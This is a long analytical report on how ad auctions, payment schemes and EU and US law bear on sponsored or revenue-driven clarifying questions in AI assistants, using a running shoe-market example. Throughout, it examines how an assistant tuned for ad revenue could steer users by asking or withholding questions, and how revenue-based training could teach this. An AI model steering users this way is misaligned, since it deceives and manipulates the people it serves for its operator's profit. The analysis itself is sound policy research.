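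The company can also misstate the user term for its own benefit. Suppose that neither shoe question bothers anyone, but the assistant claims that any question puts a burden of 10 on the user. Then showing an ad without asking wins by 15 to 14, the trail brand pays 9, and half the users see an ad for shoes they can't use. If the assistant claims a burden of 8 instead, it asks about terrain and each brand pays 8. Its revenue rises to 16 and the user still gets the best question, so a false user term doesn't always harm the user. The company can use one to raise prices in general, and whether the user benefits depends on the market.

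An honest company would still find the user term useful because it gives product teams one number to argue about and makes the trade-off between the user's interest and revenue explicit. If the company fixes and records the number before the bids arrive, an auditor can at least ask where it came from.

### Could users report their own value?

VCG was designed for people who know their own values, so the obvious alternative is to let the user bid. Suppose the user reports that they value avoiding the terrain question at 5. The assistant then switches to the targeted question, which lowers advertiser welfare from 24 to 20.25. Under VCG, the user would have to pay 3.75 for that loss, and most people would find it strange to pay an assistant not to ask them something.

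If users pay nothing for their reports, they have no reason to keep them accurate. Someone who minds the question only slightly can report a cost of 5, or 5,000, and get rid of it. That would be fine for many users, but a number that anyone can inflate for free only lets them turn the question off and can't measure a trade-off.

The assistant could instead pay the user 3.75 for accepting the terrain question. Users whose cost is below 3.75 would agree, and they couldn't gain by lying because the offer doesn't depend on what they say. But the auction may not bring in enough to cover the payment. If the user's cost is 1, the two brands pay 1 each, which leaves the assistant 1.75 short. Paying people to answer would also attract some who have no plans to buy shoes, and advertisers would learn nothing from their answers.

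A more basic obstacle is that users often don't know what a question is worth to them. The runner with the sore knee may not realize that the knee matters for choosing shoes. Users can judge how annoying a question is, which is the easy part of $u(\ell)$, but not how much more a different question would have helped them. Asking them to put a price on a question also takes more of their time than most clarifying questions do.

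### What clicks and ratings miss

The remaining option is to infer the user's interest from behavior. Clicks are the simplest kind, but *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are no public click records for ads in AI answers. When an earlier project asked people how likely they were to click, the raters agreed so little (0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1) that no statistical correction beat using the average. Language models' scores were steadier, but mostly reflected how fluent the writing was. Telling a model to answer as a person with a particular personality changed the wording of its reply but hardly affected the score.

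Turner-Smith and colleagues therefore had a model rate features of each ad, such as relevance and urgency, and used a formula to adjust the ratings for 30 simulated personalities. They trained a smaller model on the results. It passed 79% of tests of whether a score responds properly to relevance, compared with 60% to 67% for leading models asked directly. It also agreed with human judges on 86% of comparisons between two ads. That is progress on predicting which ad people prefer, but the model learned from simulated readers' click scores.

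A company with its own assistant has real click records. But advertisers pay for clicks on their ads, so an auction that also uses those clicks to measure the user's interest counts the advertiser's interest twice. Clicks on the prompt itself are slightly better evidence, since they show that the user found the prompt worth following, though not that it was the best one to offer.

Ratings have a similar gap. In Li's headphone example, the user who cares mainly about sound never learns that the other pair was the better choice, and may well click, buy and leave a good rating. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the question could even raise the rating, since people who had answered questions felt better understood.

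To estimate $u(\ell)$, a company would need to know how the same kind of user fares after different questions. The occasional random questions that an auditor would need could also help with this. The company could compare how many people return the product, buy the brand again, or come back to the assistant with the same problem. Returns would identify the runner whose knee still hurts but miss the headphone buyer, unless the company also showed some buyers the full range afterward and offered a free exchange.

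These comparisons take weeks and many users for each pair of questions. That is feasible for a fixed menu, such as ten questions about running shoes. If a language model writes new questions for every conversation, the company would have to estimate the user term for each one from similar questions it has tested. But two questions that look alike can still differ in which feature they leave out.

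## Could the assistant be paid so that the most useful question earns it most?

In the market with only a trail brand and a road brand, the assistant earns 9 if it asks no question and 0 if it asks about terrain, even though the terrain question creates the most value. The advertisers don't face this conflict, because under VCG payments each of them gains from whatever raises the total value. A different way of paying the assistant could make it gain from raising the total value too.

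The G in VCG stands for the economist Theodore Groves, who showed in 1973 that members of a team will pursue the team's goal if each is paid the value that the decision creates for everyone else. A member's own gain plus this payment equals the team's total gain, so the best decision for the team is also the best one for the member. If questions cost the assistant nothing, its Groves payment equals total advertiser welfare. Paying it a tenth of that would still rank the questions in the same order. The next table applies this to the shoe figures of Bhawalkar and colleagues, who don't consider such a payment.

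| Question | Auction revenue | 10% of advertiser welfare | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Targeted | 3.75 | 2.03 | 5.78 |
| None | 9 | 1.50 | 10.50 |

The share reverses the ranking only if it replaces the auction revenue, because ten cents on each dollar of new value can't make up for the dollar of revenue the assistant loses. Someone else would then have to collect the advertisers' payments.

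The share also removes the assistant's reason to tamper with the menu of questions. In the market with an all-terrain brand that experienced trail runners never buy from, the assistant could raise its auction revenue from 12.75 to 17 by leaving out the targeted question. With a 10% share, doing so would lower its pay from 3.53 to 3.10. The assistant would also gain from thinking of a better question than any on the menu.

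If asking questions costs the assistant something, a small share of advertiser welfare may be too little to make it ask a useful one. Suppose either question costs it 1 in computing time and impatient users. The terrain question adds 9 to advertiser welfare, so it is well worth asking, but with a 10% share the assistant earns only 0.90 more by asking it than by asking nothing. The assistant asks about terrain only if its share is above one ninth. Groves's full payment avoids this problem because the assistant then asks any question that creates more value than it costs.

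### Who would pay, and who would measure the value?

The two brands pay nothing after the terrain question, so the auction can't fund even the 2.40. A company that now earns 9 by asking nothing would also refuse to swap it for 2.40. Adding a fixed 7 to the share would bring its pay to 9.40 for the terrain question, 9.03 for the targeted one and 8.50 for asking nothing, which keeps the ranking and leaves the company slightly better off than before. The brands could afford to split the 9.40, at 4.70 each, because the terrain question raises the trail brand's expected gain from 6 to 15 and the road brand's from 0 to 9, compared with asking nothing.

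The brands would have to pay this as a fixed fee. If each paid a percentage of its reported value, the trail brand could bid one cent and the assistant would still ask about terrain and show the trail brand's ad to everyone who clicks, because those users are worth nothing to the road brand. A fixed fee keeps bids truthful, but whoever sets it has to guess how much each brand will pay before it leaves the market. When the all-terrain brand joins, for example, the road brand no longer wins any users and has no reason to pay a fee.

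Measuring the value is harder than funding the payment, because the assistant itself estimates the conversion rates used to calculate advertiser welfare. If it overstates all of them by a fifth, its share rises from 2.40 to 2.88 even if sales stay the same. Using actual sales instead would prevent this, as long as someone other than the assistant counts them, perhaps the firm that processes the payments.

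Even then, an advertiser that wants a favor from the assistant could raise the assistant's earnings for free by inflating its own bid. If the trail brand bids 500 instead of 50, the assistant still asks about terrain and the trail brand still pays nothing, but the assistant's 10% share rises from 2.40 to 15.90.

Even a perfect measure of advertiser welfare would leave out the user's welfare. The question about the sore knee creates no more advertiser welfare than asking nothing, so it would earn the assistant 1.50, compared with 2.40 for the terrain question. To change this, the payment would have to include the user's welfare, which the assistant couldn't estimate itself because its pay would depend on the estimate.

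### Why bidders gain from information and the auctioneer may not

VCG already gives every bidder the right incentive to gather information before bidding when values are private, meaning that what a bidder learns concerns only its own value. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) show this in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*.

A small example shows why this doesn't help with the assistant. A bidder knows that an ad slot is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 to it, and its only rival bids 7 in a second-price auction. If the bidder doesn't find out which value is right, it bids the average, 8, and wins and pays 7. If it does find out, it wins only when the slot is worth 12. Otherwise the rival wins and pays 4.

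| | Bidder's gain | Rival's gain | Seller's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder doesn't investigate | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Bidder investigates | 2.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 9.50 |

The investigation raises the total value by 1.50 and the bidder's own gain by the same amount, so the bidder will pay for it whenever it costs less than 1.50. The seller loses 1.50, much as Ganuza's auctioneer loses revenue by informing two bidders. Bergemann and Välimäki's result applies to those who make VCG payments, so it does not cover the assistant, which receives them.

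Letting the advertisers ask the questions wouldn't clearly solve the problem either. A trail brand that asks a runner about terrain learns about the road brand's prospects as well as its own. Bergemann and Välimäki show that when values have a common element like this, it is in general impossible to get both the right amount of information gathering and the right allocation.

### What commissions and flat fees reward

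Companies already use simpler arrangements than Groves payments. The next table compares what the assistant would earn per user if it received $5 for every sale or $2 for every ad it shows. In both cases, the assistant picks the ad most likely to lead to a sale.

| Payment | Terrain | Targeted | None | Sore knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end auction | 0 | 3.75 | 9 | 9 |
| Commission, $5 per sale | 3.00 | 2.63 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
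| Flat fee, $2 per ad shown | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The commission ranks the first three options correctly. Like a first-price auction, it pays more for a better match, but advertisers can't lower it by bidding less. It doesn't reward the knee question or the advice that an old pair will last another year.

Unequal commissions can lead the assistant to steer users again. Suppose the trail brand in the market with the all-terrain brand pays $10 per sale and the other two pay $3. The assistant earns $4.20 from the terrain question and $4.05 from the targeted one, so it asks about terrain, and fewer users find something to buy. The terrain question earns more once the trail brand pays more than about 2.7 times what the others pay.

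The flat fee removes the assistant's reason to avoid the terrain question but gives it no reason to ask it. If asking takes any effort, the assistant won't ask it. And if every further turn has room for another ad, a pointless question pays the assistant as much as a good one.

Economists have studied the same choice for human advisers, such as mortgage brokers and sellers of pension plans. In the model of Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, an adviser recommends either a specialized product or a basic one. It earns a commission $t$ if the customer buys the specialized product. It also loses an amount $\rho$, through a fine or lost business, if the customer ends up with the wrong one. The adviser recommends the specialized product whenever the chance that it suits the customer is above

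$$q^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2\rho}$$

If a bad match costs the adviser 10 and there is no commission, the adviser recommends the specialized product only when it is at least 50% sure the product suits the customer. A commission of 4 lowers that threshold to 30%. With a commission of 10 or more, the adviser recommends the product to everyone and doesn't try to learn anything about them.

A moderate commission can nevertheless make the adviser ask more questions. Suppose the specialized product suits 30% of customers. Without a commission, the adviser can recommend the basic product to everyone and be right 70% of the time, so further questions rarely change its mind. With a commission of 4 on the specialized product, it is undecided before it asks anything, and almost any answer will determine which product it recommends. The adviser therefore works hardest at this level to find out what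 the customer needs. Inderst and Ottaviani show that the total gain to everyone is highest when the commission is between zero and this level. Likewise, an assistant on a flat fee may never look for the few users who need an unusual shoe, whereas a modest commission on that shoe would give it a reason to ask.

This argument depends on customers understanding that the commission biases the advice. When they don't, sellers earn the most by making the advice free and putting its whole cost into the price of the product, which pays for a larger commission. Customers then underestimate how often the free service will send them to the more expensive product. A free, ad-funded assistant looks much the same from the outside, although many people would presumably use one even if they understood its incentives.

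Commissions also depend on which sellers are competing. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) considers two sellers who pay the same adviser. If their costs are equal, their commissions cancel out and customers get the right product, even if the adviser cares little about suitability. A seller with lower costs pays more and wins more recommendations, which is efficient up to a point because its product uses fewer resources. The trail brand's $10 could therefore reflect lower production costs or an attempt to buy attention, and we can't tell which from the size of the commission alone.

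The harm also depends on what the favored seller does with its advantage. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) distinguish markets where sellers' and consumers' interests align from those where they conflict. When interests align, the favored seller gives consumers more for their money than its rival does, so biased advice can serve them better than neutral advice would. When interests conflict, the favored seller offers a worse deal and consumers lose. Shoe pricing seems to fit the conflicting case, since a brand that knows the assistant will send it every trail runner can charge them more. The auction model leaves this out because it fixes each brand's value for a sale.

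### Subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same tonight whatever the assistant asks, so the assistant gains from a good question only if it makes the user more likely to renew. Still, the prospect of renewal can reward the assistant for asking the knee question or advising the user to keep the old shoes, which neither a commission nor a flat fee does.

*Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) analyzes how charging users changes a platform's behavior. Visitors come for some content, and the platform decides what share of them must look at an ad first. Diverting visitors earns ad revenue but makes the platform less attractive. In one example, the cost of looking at a page is spread evenly across visitors, from nothing to one dollar. Suppose the platform earns 10 cents when a visitor sees the content and 40 cents when one sees the ad.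 If access is free, the formula in the example implies that the platform diverts half its visitors. If it can charge for access and the content is worth at least 60 cents to visitors, it diverts nobody, because visitors will pay more for a service that doesn't waste their time.

The result holds only if the most profitable access price isn't negative. A platform that pays or subsidizes people to use it diverts them more, to recover the money.

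Even a service that users pay for can have reasons to steer them. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) find that fixed fees generally reduce diversion without ending it. They give the example of Netflix's DVD service, which charged a subscription but recommended a different film when the one that best suited a customer was in short supply. An assistant has computing costs instead of a limited stock of DVDs, so it might steer users toward a question that ends the conversation quickly rather than one that leads to a long and useful answer.

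Many companies now sell subscriptions and ads together. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, report that ChatGPT's ads reached a yearly revenue rate of $1 billion in August, and that users could avoid ads by paying or by accepting fewer free messages. They model a company with no competitors that chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Advertising lowers the quality users experience, for instance when a sponsor's influence leads the assistant to recommend a less suitable product.

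In this model, ads can fund useful service for people whom a subscription-only company would not serve. But the mid-tier plans get worse, which makes subscribers to the ad-free plan less willing to switch to a cheaper one. The company can then charge them more for the same service. Poor questions on the cheaper plans might therefore bring in money both from advertisers and from subscribers who pay to avoid those questions.

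Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than no limit or a ban, because some of the ad revenue pays for better answers. When computing gets cheaper, the company shows fewer ads on partly ad-supported plans, but its total ad revenue can still rise because a better assistant makes each remaining ad more valuable. So a drop in the number of ads is weak evidence that the company has less to gain from steering.

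### Do competition and reputation restrain the assistant?

An assistant that steers users risks losing them, which is apparently why Perplexity gave up its ads. In the two-brand market, the assistant earns $9 more by staying silent than by asking the terrain question. If one user in a hundred notices the missing question and leaves for good, staying silent is still more profitable unless a lost user is worth more than $900 to the company. If one in ten leaves, that threshold falls to $90. Concern for reputation therefore deters steering best when users notice bad questions, can easily go elsewhere, and would otherwise have stayed for a long time.

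The first of these conditions is the least likely to hold. A user can see how many ads an assistant shows but not which questions it chose not to ask. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) assume that users learn how much a platform diverts its visitors before they choose it, for instance from reviews. They note that if the platform could change how much it diverts users after they had arrived, it would divert everyone. An assistant can change its questions from one conversation to the next, so reviews may protect users less than they would in the model.

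Competition reduces biased advice in some models but not in others. In their 2010 paper, Inderst and Ottaviani find that better alternatives force down the price of the specialized product, and with it the commission that the price funds. Customers who don't see through the adviser's incentives then get less biased advice, at least when the adviser cares little about suitability. Competition is a more realistic safeguard than relying on users to be watchful, because customers have to compare prices but don't have to recognize bad advice.

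Hagiu and Jullien, by contrast, find that competing platforms divert users at least as much as a monopoly does. Their monopolist hasn't yet reached everyone, so it can attract new users by diverting users less, and it keeps more of the benefit than a competitor would. The comparison reverses if the monopolist already has every user, because it has nobody left to attract. Diversion is highest when people use both platforms anyway and the platforms compete only for an advertiser. AI assistants may be in this position if people keep several on their phones and the companies that own them compete for the same advertising budgets.

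Competing platforms divert users less when users see them as more interchangeable. Remembering years of conversations helps an assistant ask better questions, but it also makes the assistant harder to replace, which weakens the competitive pressure to ask them.

Advertisers can also raise the commission when an adviser stands to lose more from bad advice. In the formula for $q^*$, raising $\rho$ from 10 to 20 moves the threshold from 30% to 40% if the commission stays at 4, but a commission of 8 moves it back to 30%. Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *When Liability is Not Enough*, model firms that pay advisers bonuses. When the advisers' liability increases, the firms raise the bonuses and the bias stays the same. The same could happen with reputation. If an assistant puts more weight on keeping users, advertisers who value a steered question highly enough can offer more for it.

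## What limits on steering come from outside the auction?

Adding a user term to the auction or changing how the assistant is paid still leaves advertising involved in the choice of question. A company could keep advertising out of that choice by using two systems. The first would pick the clarifying question without seeing bids or revenue, and the second would match an ad to the conversation after the user has responded. This report calls this arrangement separation. It differs from holding separate auctions for the prompt and the ad because nobody bids on the question.

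### What separation costs

Advertisers still do best by bidding honestly. Their bids can't change the question, so only an ordinary second-price auction for the ad slot remains, and no advertiser pays for a first-stage externality.

In the three-brand market where experienced trail runners never buy from the all-terrain brand, suppose the first system picks the question that helps the most users find something to buy.

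| How the assistant picks the question | Question | Advertiser welfare | Assistant's revenue | Conversions per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end auction | Targeted | 35.25 | 12.75 | 82.5 |
| Separation | Targeted | 35.25 | 9 | 82.5 |
| For its own revenue | Terrain | 31 | 17 | 70 |

Here separation leaves the advertisers and the user no worse off, and the assistant loses only the 3.75 that the all-terrain brand used to pay for changing the question.

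Advertisers do lose under the separated system when their values would change which question is chosen. If a sale were worth 200 to the trail brand instead of 50, the end-to-end auction would switch to the terrain question, which would create 76 in advertiser welfare. The separated system chooses the question without using that value, so it would stay with the targeted question, which creates 69. Users are better off with the targeted question, because 82.5 in 100 find shoes, compared with 70 in 100 with the terrain question.

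The loss can be much larger. In the two-brand market, a system that asks the runner about the sore knee leaves advertisers with 15 instead of 24. In the thirty-advertiser market, if the most useful question for the user reveals nothing about which advertiser fits, nine tenths of the advertising value is lost. A company that adopts separation has to accept such losses, and one that depends on ad revenue might not want to.

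It also has to decide what information the first system may use. Without information about the products for sale, the system may generate a question about a feature that no shoe has. But if it is trained on ad clicks to judge what is useful, it will recognize only needs that advertisers serve, and the knee question will again score zero. The system would need information about products and users from outside the ad business.

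### What companies promise

OpenAI has made the most detailed public commitments. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January before the first ads ran, lists five principles. Under "answer independence", OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of ads as saying that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

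In October, two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the machinery in a post whose title Targeted News Service gives as *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ads pass through these steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to look for possible ads.
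2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters handle targeting, policy, budgets and duplicates.
4. An auction tool, not the model, sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The ad goes below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The ad services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the reply, so an ad outage doesn't delay the answer. This is close to the second half of separation, in which the conversation comes first and the ad follows from it. OpenAI also tells advertisers that the ad system aims to maximize "both advertiser and user value", but doesn't say how it weights the two.

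However, the principles are about answers and don't mention suggested questions. A clarifying question inside a reply is arguably part of the answer. It is less clear whether a clickable suggestion below the reply is too, and that is where a sponsored prompt would appear.

One of OpenAI's own safeguards shows why the promise needs to cover questions. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) rules out ads near sensitive topics such as health while the test runs. If a runner says that running hurts, the conversation may become one about health and lose its ad slot. An assistant that chose questions for revenue would then have a reason to avoid the subject. In the shoe auction, by contrast, the knee question only failed to earn more than asking nothing.

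New formats will also test the boundary between ads and answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September 2026 that the company was testing Sponsored Agents, which are sponsored by a business and can talk with users who click its ad. These agents will presumably ask clarifying questions too, on the seller's behalf. That seems less troubling than a steered question from ChatGPT itself, because the user has just clicked an ad, but the two conversations look alike. The Next Web (2026) warned that an earlier conversational format could blur the line between commercial and organic content. Stellar Moments, summarizing a podcast with OpenAI's head of ads, describes a later stage in which ChatGPT would look for products and deals that suit the user. It isn't clear what separating ads from answers would mean once the same system asks the questions and arranges the sale.

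Google and Microsoft already have policies that, according to Bhawalkar and colleagues, keep bids and ad revenue out of suggested queries. Google's pages for ordinary users are less explicit. Its help page on autocomplete lists what predictions depend on, including common searches, language, location, trends and the user's past searches. None of these is commercial, but the page doesn't rule out revenue as a factor. In *Our Honest Results Policy*, Google promises that advertisers get no ranking boost for their web listings and that ads are always labeled, but it doesn't mention suggestions.

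Google acknowledges in its content policies that people may find search features, including predictions and refinements, more credible than ordinary web results because of how they look.

Google's exception for related searches on publishers' web pages lets publishers use a measure that Bhawalkar and colleagues call "funnel RPM". RPM is revenue per thousand views, and the funnel is the path from seeing a suggestion to clicking an ad on the page that follows. A publisher that ranks suggestions this way doesn't need to know any advertiser's bid, because funnel RPM already reflects the value of the bids.

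Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It promoted this decision with a Super Bowl commercial, which Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) calls a "not-so-subtle swipe" at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the campaign "dishonest", and Inkboard agrees with him on the details because ChatGPT's ads appear below its responses, not in them. An assistant without ads has no advertiser to steer for, but its developer can still have reasons to steer users toward a more expensive plan or a conversation that costs less to run.

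### How the bias can come back

Even if the system that picks questions never sees bids or revenue, a product team can reintroduce the bias by releasing whichever version earns the most, just as it could with menus. For example, if version A asks the targeted question in the three-brand market and earns $9 per user, while version B asks about terrain and earns $17, a team choosing by revenue would release version B.

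The team may also count how many users find shoes. Version B does worse on that by 12.5 users in 100, but it brings in $800 more from the same hundred. The team will release version B unless it thinks that each user who finds shoes is worth more than $64 to the company. Neither version has ever seen a bid, and an inspector who read the code would find the separation intact. (These are new calculations from the shoe example.)

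Hiding revenue from the team may not be enough. If the team counts clicks on suggestions, version B wins again, because half of users click the terrain question and only a quarter click the targeted one. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent rules out only one of many such measures. A measure of trust might help. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had no impact on consumer trust metrics and that users rarely dismissed them, but users can't lose trust over a question they never saw.

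Training can have the same effect as release decisions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust the responses of a model that a company had trained or fine-tuned to earn ad revenue. If a model is rewarded for whole conversations, and those that end in a purchase score higher, it can learn which questions lead to purchases even without information about who advertises. Effective separation would have to cover the training data and every figure the team looks at before a release.

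Outside researchers could test part of this by opening many identical conversations on ChatGPT accounts with and without ads and comparing the questions ChatGPT asks. Both kinds of account would have to run the same model. A difference would suggest a leak, but finding none would prove less, since a system tuned on the revenue from free users might serve everybody. Independent work on ChatGPT's ads has begun with a different question. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them.

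Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that companies that want trust will need to make commitments on transparency and reliability and keep them "consistently and verifiably". Verification is the harder part here. Someone with access to the code can fairly easily check a promise about it, but checking a promise about why a team preferred one version over another requires records of the team's experiments.

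### What a label can show

If a company doesn't separate prompts from advertising, it can at least label them. A label tells the user that money was involved and perhaps whose money it was. The user can then discount the suggestion, as people do when a shop assistant on commission praises a jacket. (Experiments suggest that many users miss such labels or choose the sponsored product anyway.)

But even a user who reads every "Sponsored" label can't work out what the assistant would have asked without the ads. If the sponsored prompt "I am looking for trail running shoes" replaces a question about a sore knee, the user never sees that question, whereas a shopper who distrusts a labeled ad for trail shoes can still look at the other shoes on the page.

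It may also be unclear whose name belongs on the label. In the two-brand market, the terrain question wins the end-to-end auction because of both brands' bids, and neither brand pays anything, so it would be wrong to label the question as sponsored by the trail brand or by both. When the assistant earns the most by asking nothing, there is no prompt to label.

The label's wording matters as well. In 2024, Google labeled some search ads "People also consider", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads With People Also Consider Label* (2024). The phrase reads like a suggestion based on what other people do, and a user might see an unpaid follow-up question the same way.

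A more informative label would name the alternative: "We chose this question partly for advertising. Without ads, we would have asked whether running hurts." The company could make both lines clickable. This remedy also depends on separation, because the company would need a second system that picks a question without considering ads. The company could still choose a weak alternative on purpose, but the user would at least see a second question, and an auditor could compare the two across thousands of conversations.

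### US law

Bhawalkar and colleagues, who all list Google Research as an affiliation, write that company policies and regulation might limit what is feasible, but they make no claims about either. As of December 2026, no court or regulator in the United States or the European Union appears to have ruled on a sponsored clarifying prompt, so how existing rules would apply is partly a matter of judgment.

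In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that is likely to affect what they do. In 2015, the agency applied this standard to native advertising, or ads that look like the material around them. An ad breaks the rule if its format misleads people about whether it is an ad. A disclosure after the click comes too late, because the deception has already led the user to click.

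An unlabeled prompt that a brand has paid for fits this description because it sits among unpaid suggestions, looks like them, and might not get a click from a user who knew about the payment. The FTC also told search engines in 2013 that they should distinguish paid results from natural ones, whatever form search takes in the future. A 2023 blog post by its staff, which isn't binding, went further and comes close to describing the problem. It argued that people should know if a chatbot's response steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

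The 2015 guidance for businesses also casts doubt on labels such as "Sponsored by", which readers may take to mean that a company funded the material without influencing it. Perplexity's format, where the brand paid for the question and Perplexity generated the answer, could give users that impression, and it might be accurate there. But the impression would be false if the auction picked the question because of the brand's bid.

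The rules help less when no advertiser bought the question. If an assistant asks "iPhone or Android?" because the answer makes the next ad more valuable, the question isn't an ad in the usual sense. The FTC could argue that the assistant deceives users by presenting a revenue-driven question as help. That argument would be much stronger against a company that has promised independent answers. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deceptive, especially promises about privacy, and it presumes that express claims matter to consumers. Such a company therefore takes on a legal risk if it later tunes its questions to raise ad revenue, provided that a court counts a question as part of an answer.

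The FTC can also bring an unfairness claim, which doesn't require a false impression. It must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, and people can't avoid harm from a question they don't know about. But the company would cite the free service that the ads pay for as a benefit. The agency would also need evidence of what the assistant would otherwise have asked, which would be hard to get without the kind of log an auction auditor would use.

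### EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most specific labeling rule. For each ad, Article 26 requires online platforms to show users in real time that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if someone else did, and the main reasons they are seeing it. The rule covers a prompt that a brand buys on a shopping platform such as Amazon's, but it doesn't require the platform to show which suggestions the prompt replaced.

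The act defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. This definition is hard to apply to the end-to-end auction, where the payment is for a combination of question and ad, and is zero after the terrain question in the two-brand market. A regulator would probably consider the arrangement as a whole rather than let the label depend on one zero payment, but the wording is open to dispute. An unsponsored question that the assistant chose for revenue seems even less likely to count as an advertisement.

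Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One of its examples is giving some choices more prominence when asking the user for a decision, which is a fair description of a steered prompt. But the article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, and the directive covers most of what companies do to sell things to consumers.

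Both articles also apply only to online platforms, which store information from their users and spread it to the public. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, so a stand-alone assistant may fall outside the definition. If it counts as a very large online search engine, the act still requires it to assess the systemic risks of its service, including those from its advertising system, and to keep a public archive of its ads. The archive records each ad's content, sponsor and audience, so researchers could find the prompts that brands had bought but not the questions they displaced.

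The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive avoids this problem because it applies to any business that deals with consumers. Hiding the commercial intent of a practice can be a misleading omission. The directive's blacklist, which bans some practices in all circumstances, includes showing search results with undisclosed paid ads or paid rankings. It is unsettled whether a suggested question counts as a search result. "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?" puts one brand's products ahead of others, much as a paid ranking would, while the terrain question names no product.

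The directive's general clause seems the most promising rule in either jurisdiction for questions that nobody bought. It bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort, or are likely to distort, an average consumer's economic behavior. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, that behavior includes continuing to use a service, viewing advertising and clicking a link. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in the 2024 *Compass Banca* case that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. An authority would still have to show that a diligent assistant would have asked something else, and no established standard defines a diligent clarifying question.

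The directive helps enforcement by letting courts and authorities require a business to provide evidence for its factual claims. They could ask a company that says ads don't influence its answers to prove it, perhaps with results from the tests it used to choose which version to release.

The AI Act sets a higher bar for a ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. Getting a user to buy trail shoes they didn't need is unlikely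 to count as significant harm, but using a chain of questions to lead someone in serious debt to a payday lender might. The act also separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to their economic situation where that causes such harm.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gaps. It grew out of a 2024 review of EU consumer law, and in 2025 the Commission consulted the public on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. The Commission's work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Any proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so as of December 2026 the act imposes no duties. Its effect on clarifying prompts will depend largely on whether the final text covers how a company chooses what to show, or only what the interface shows.
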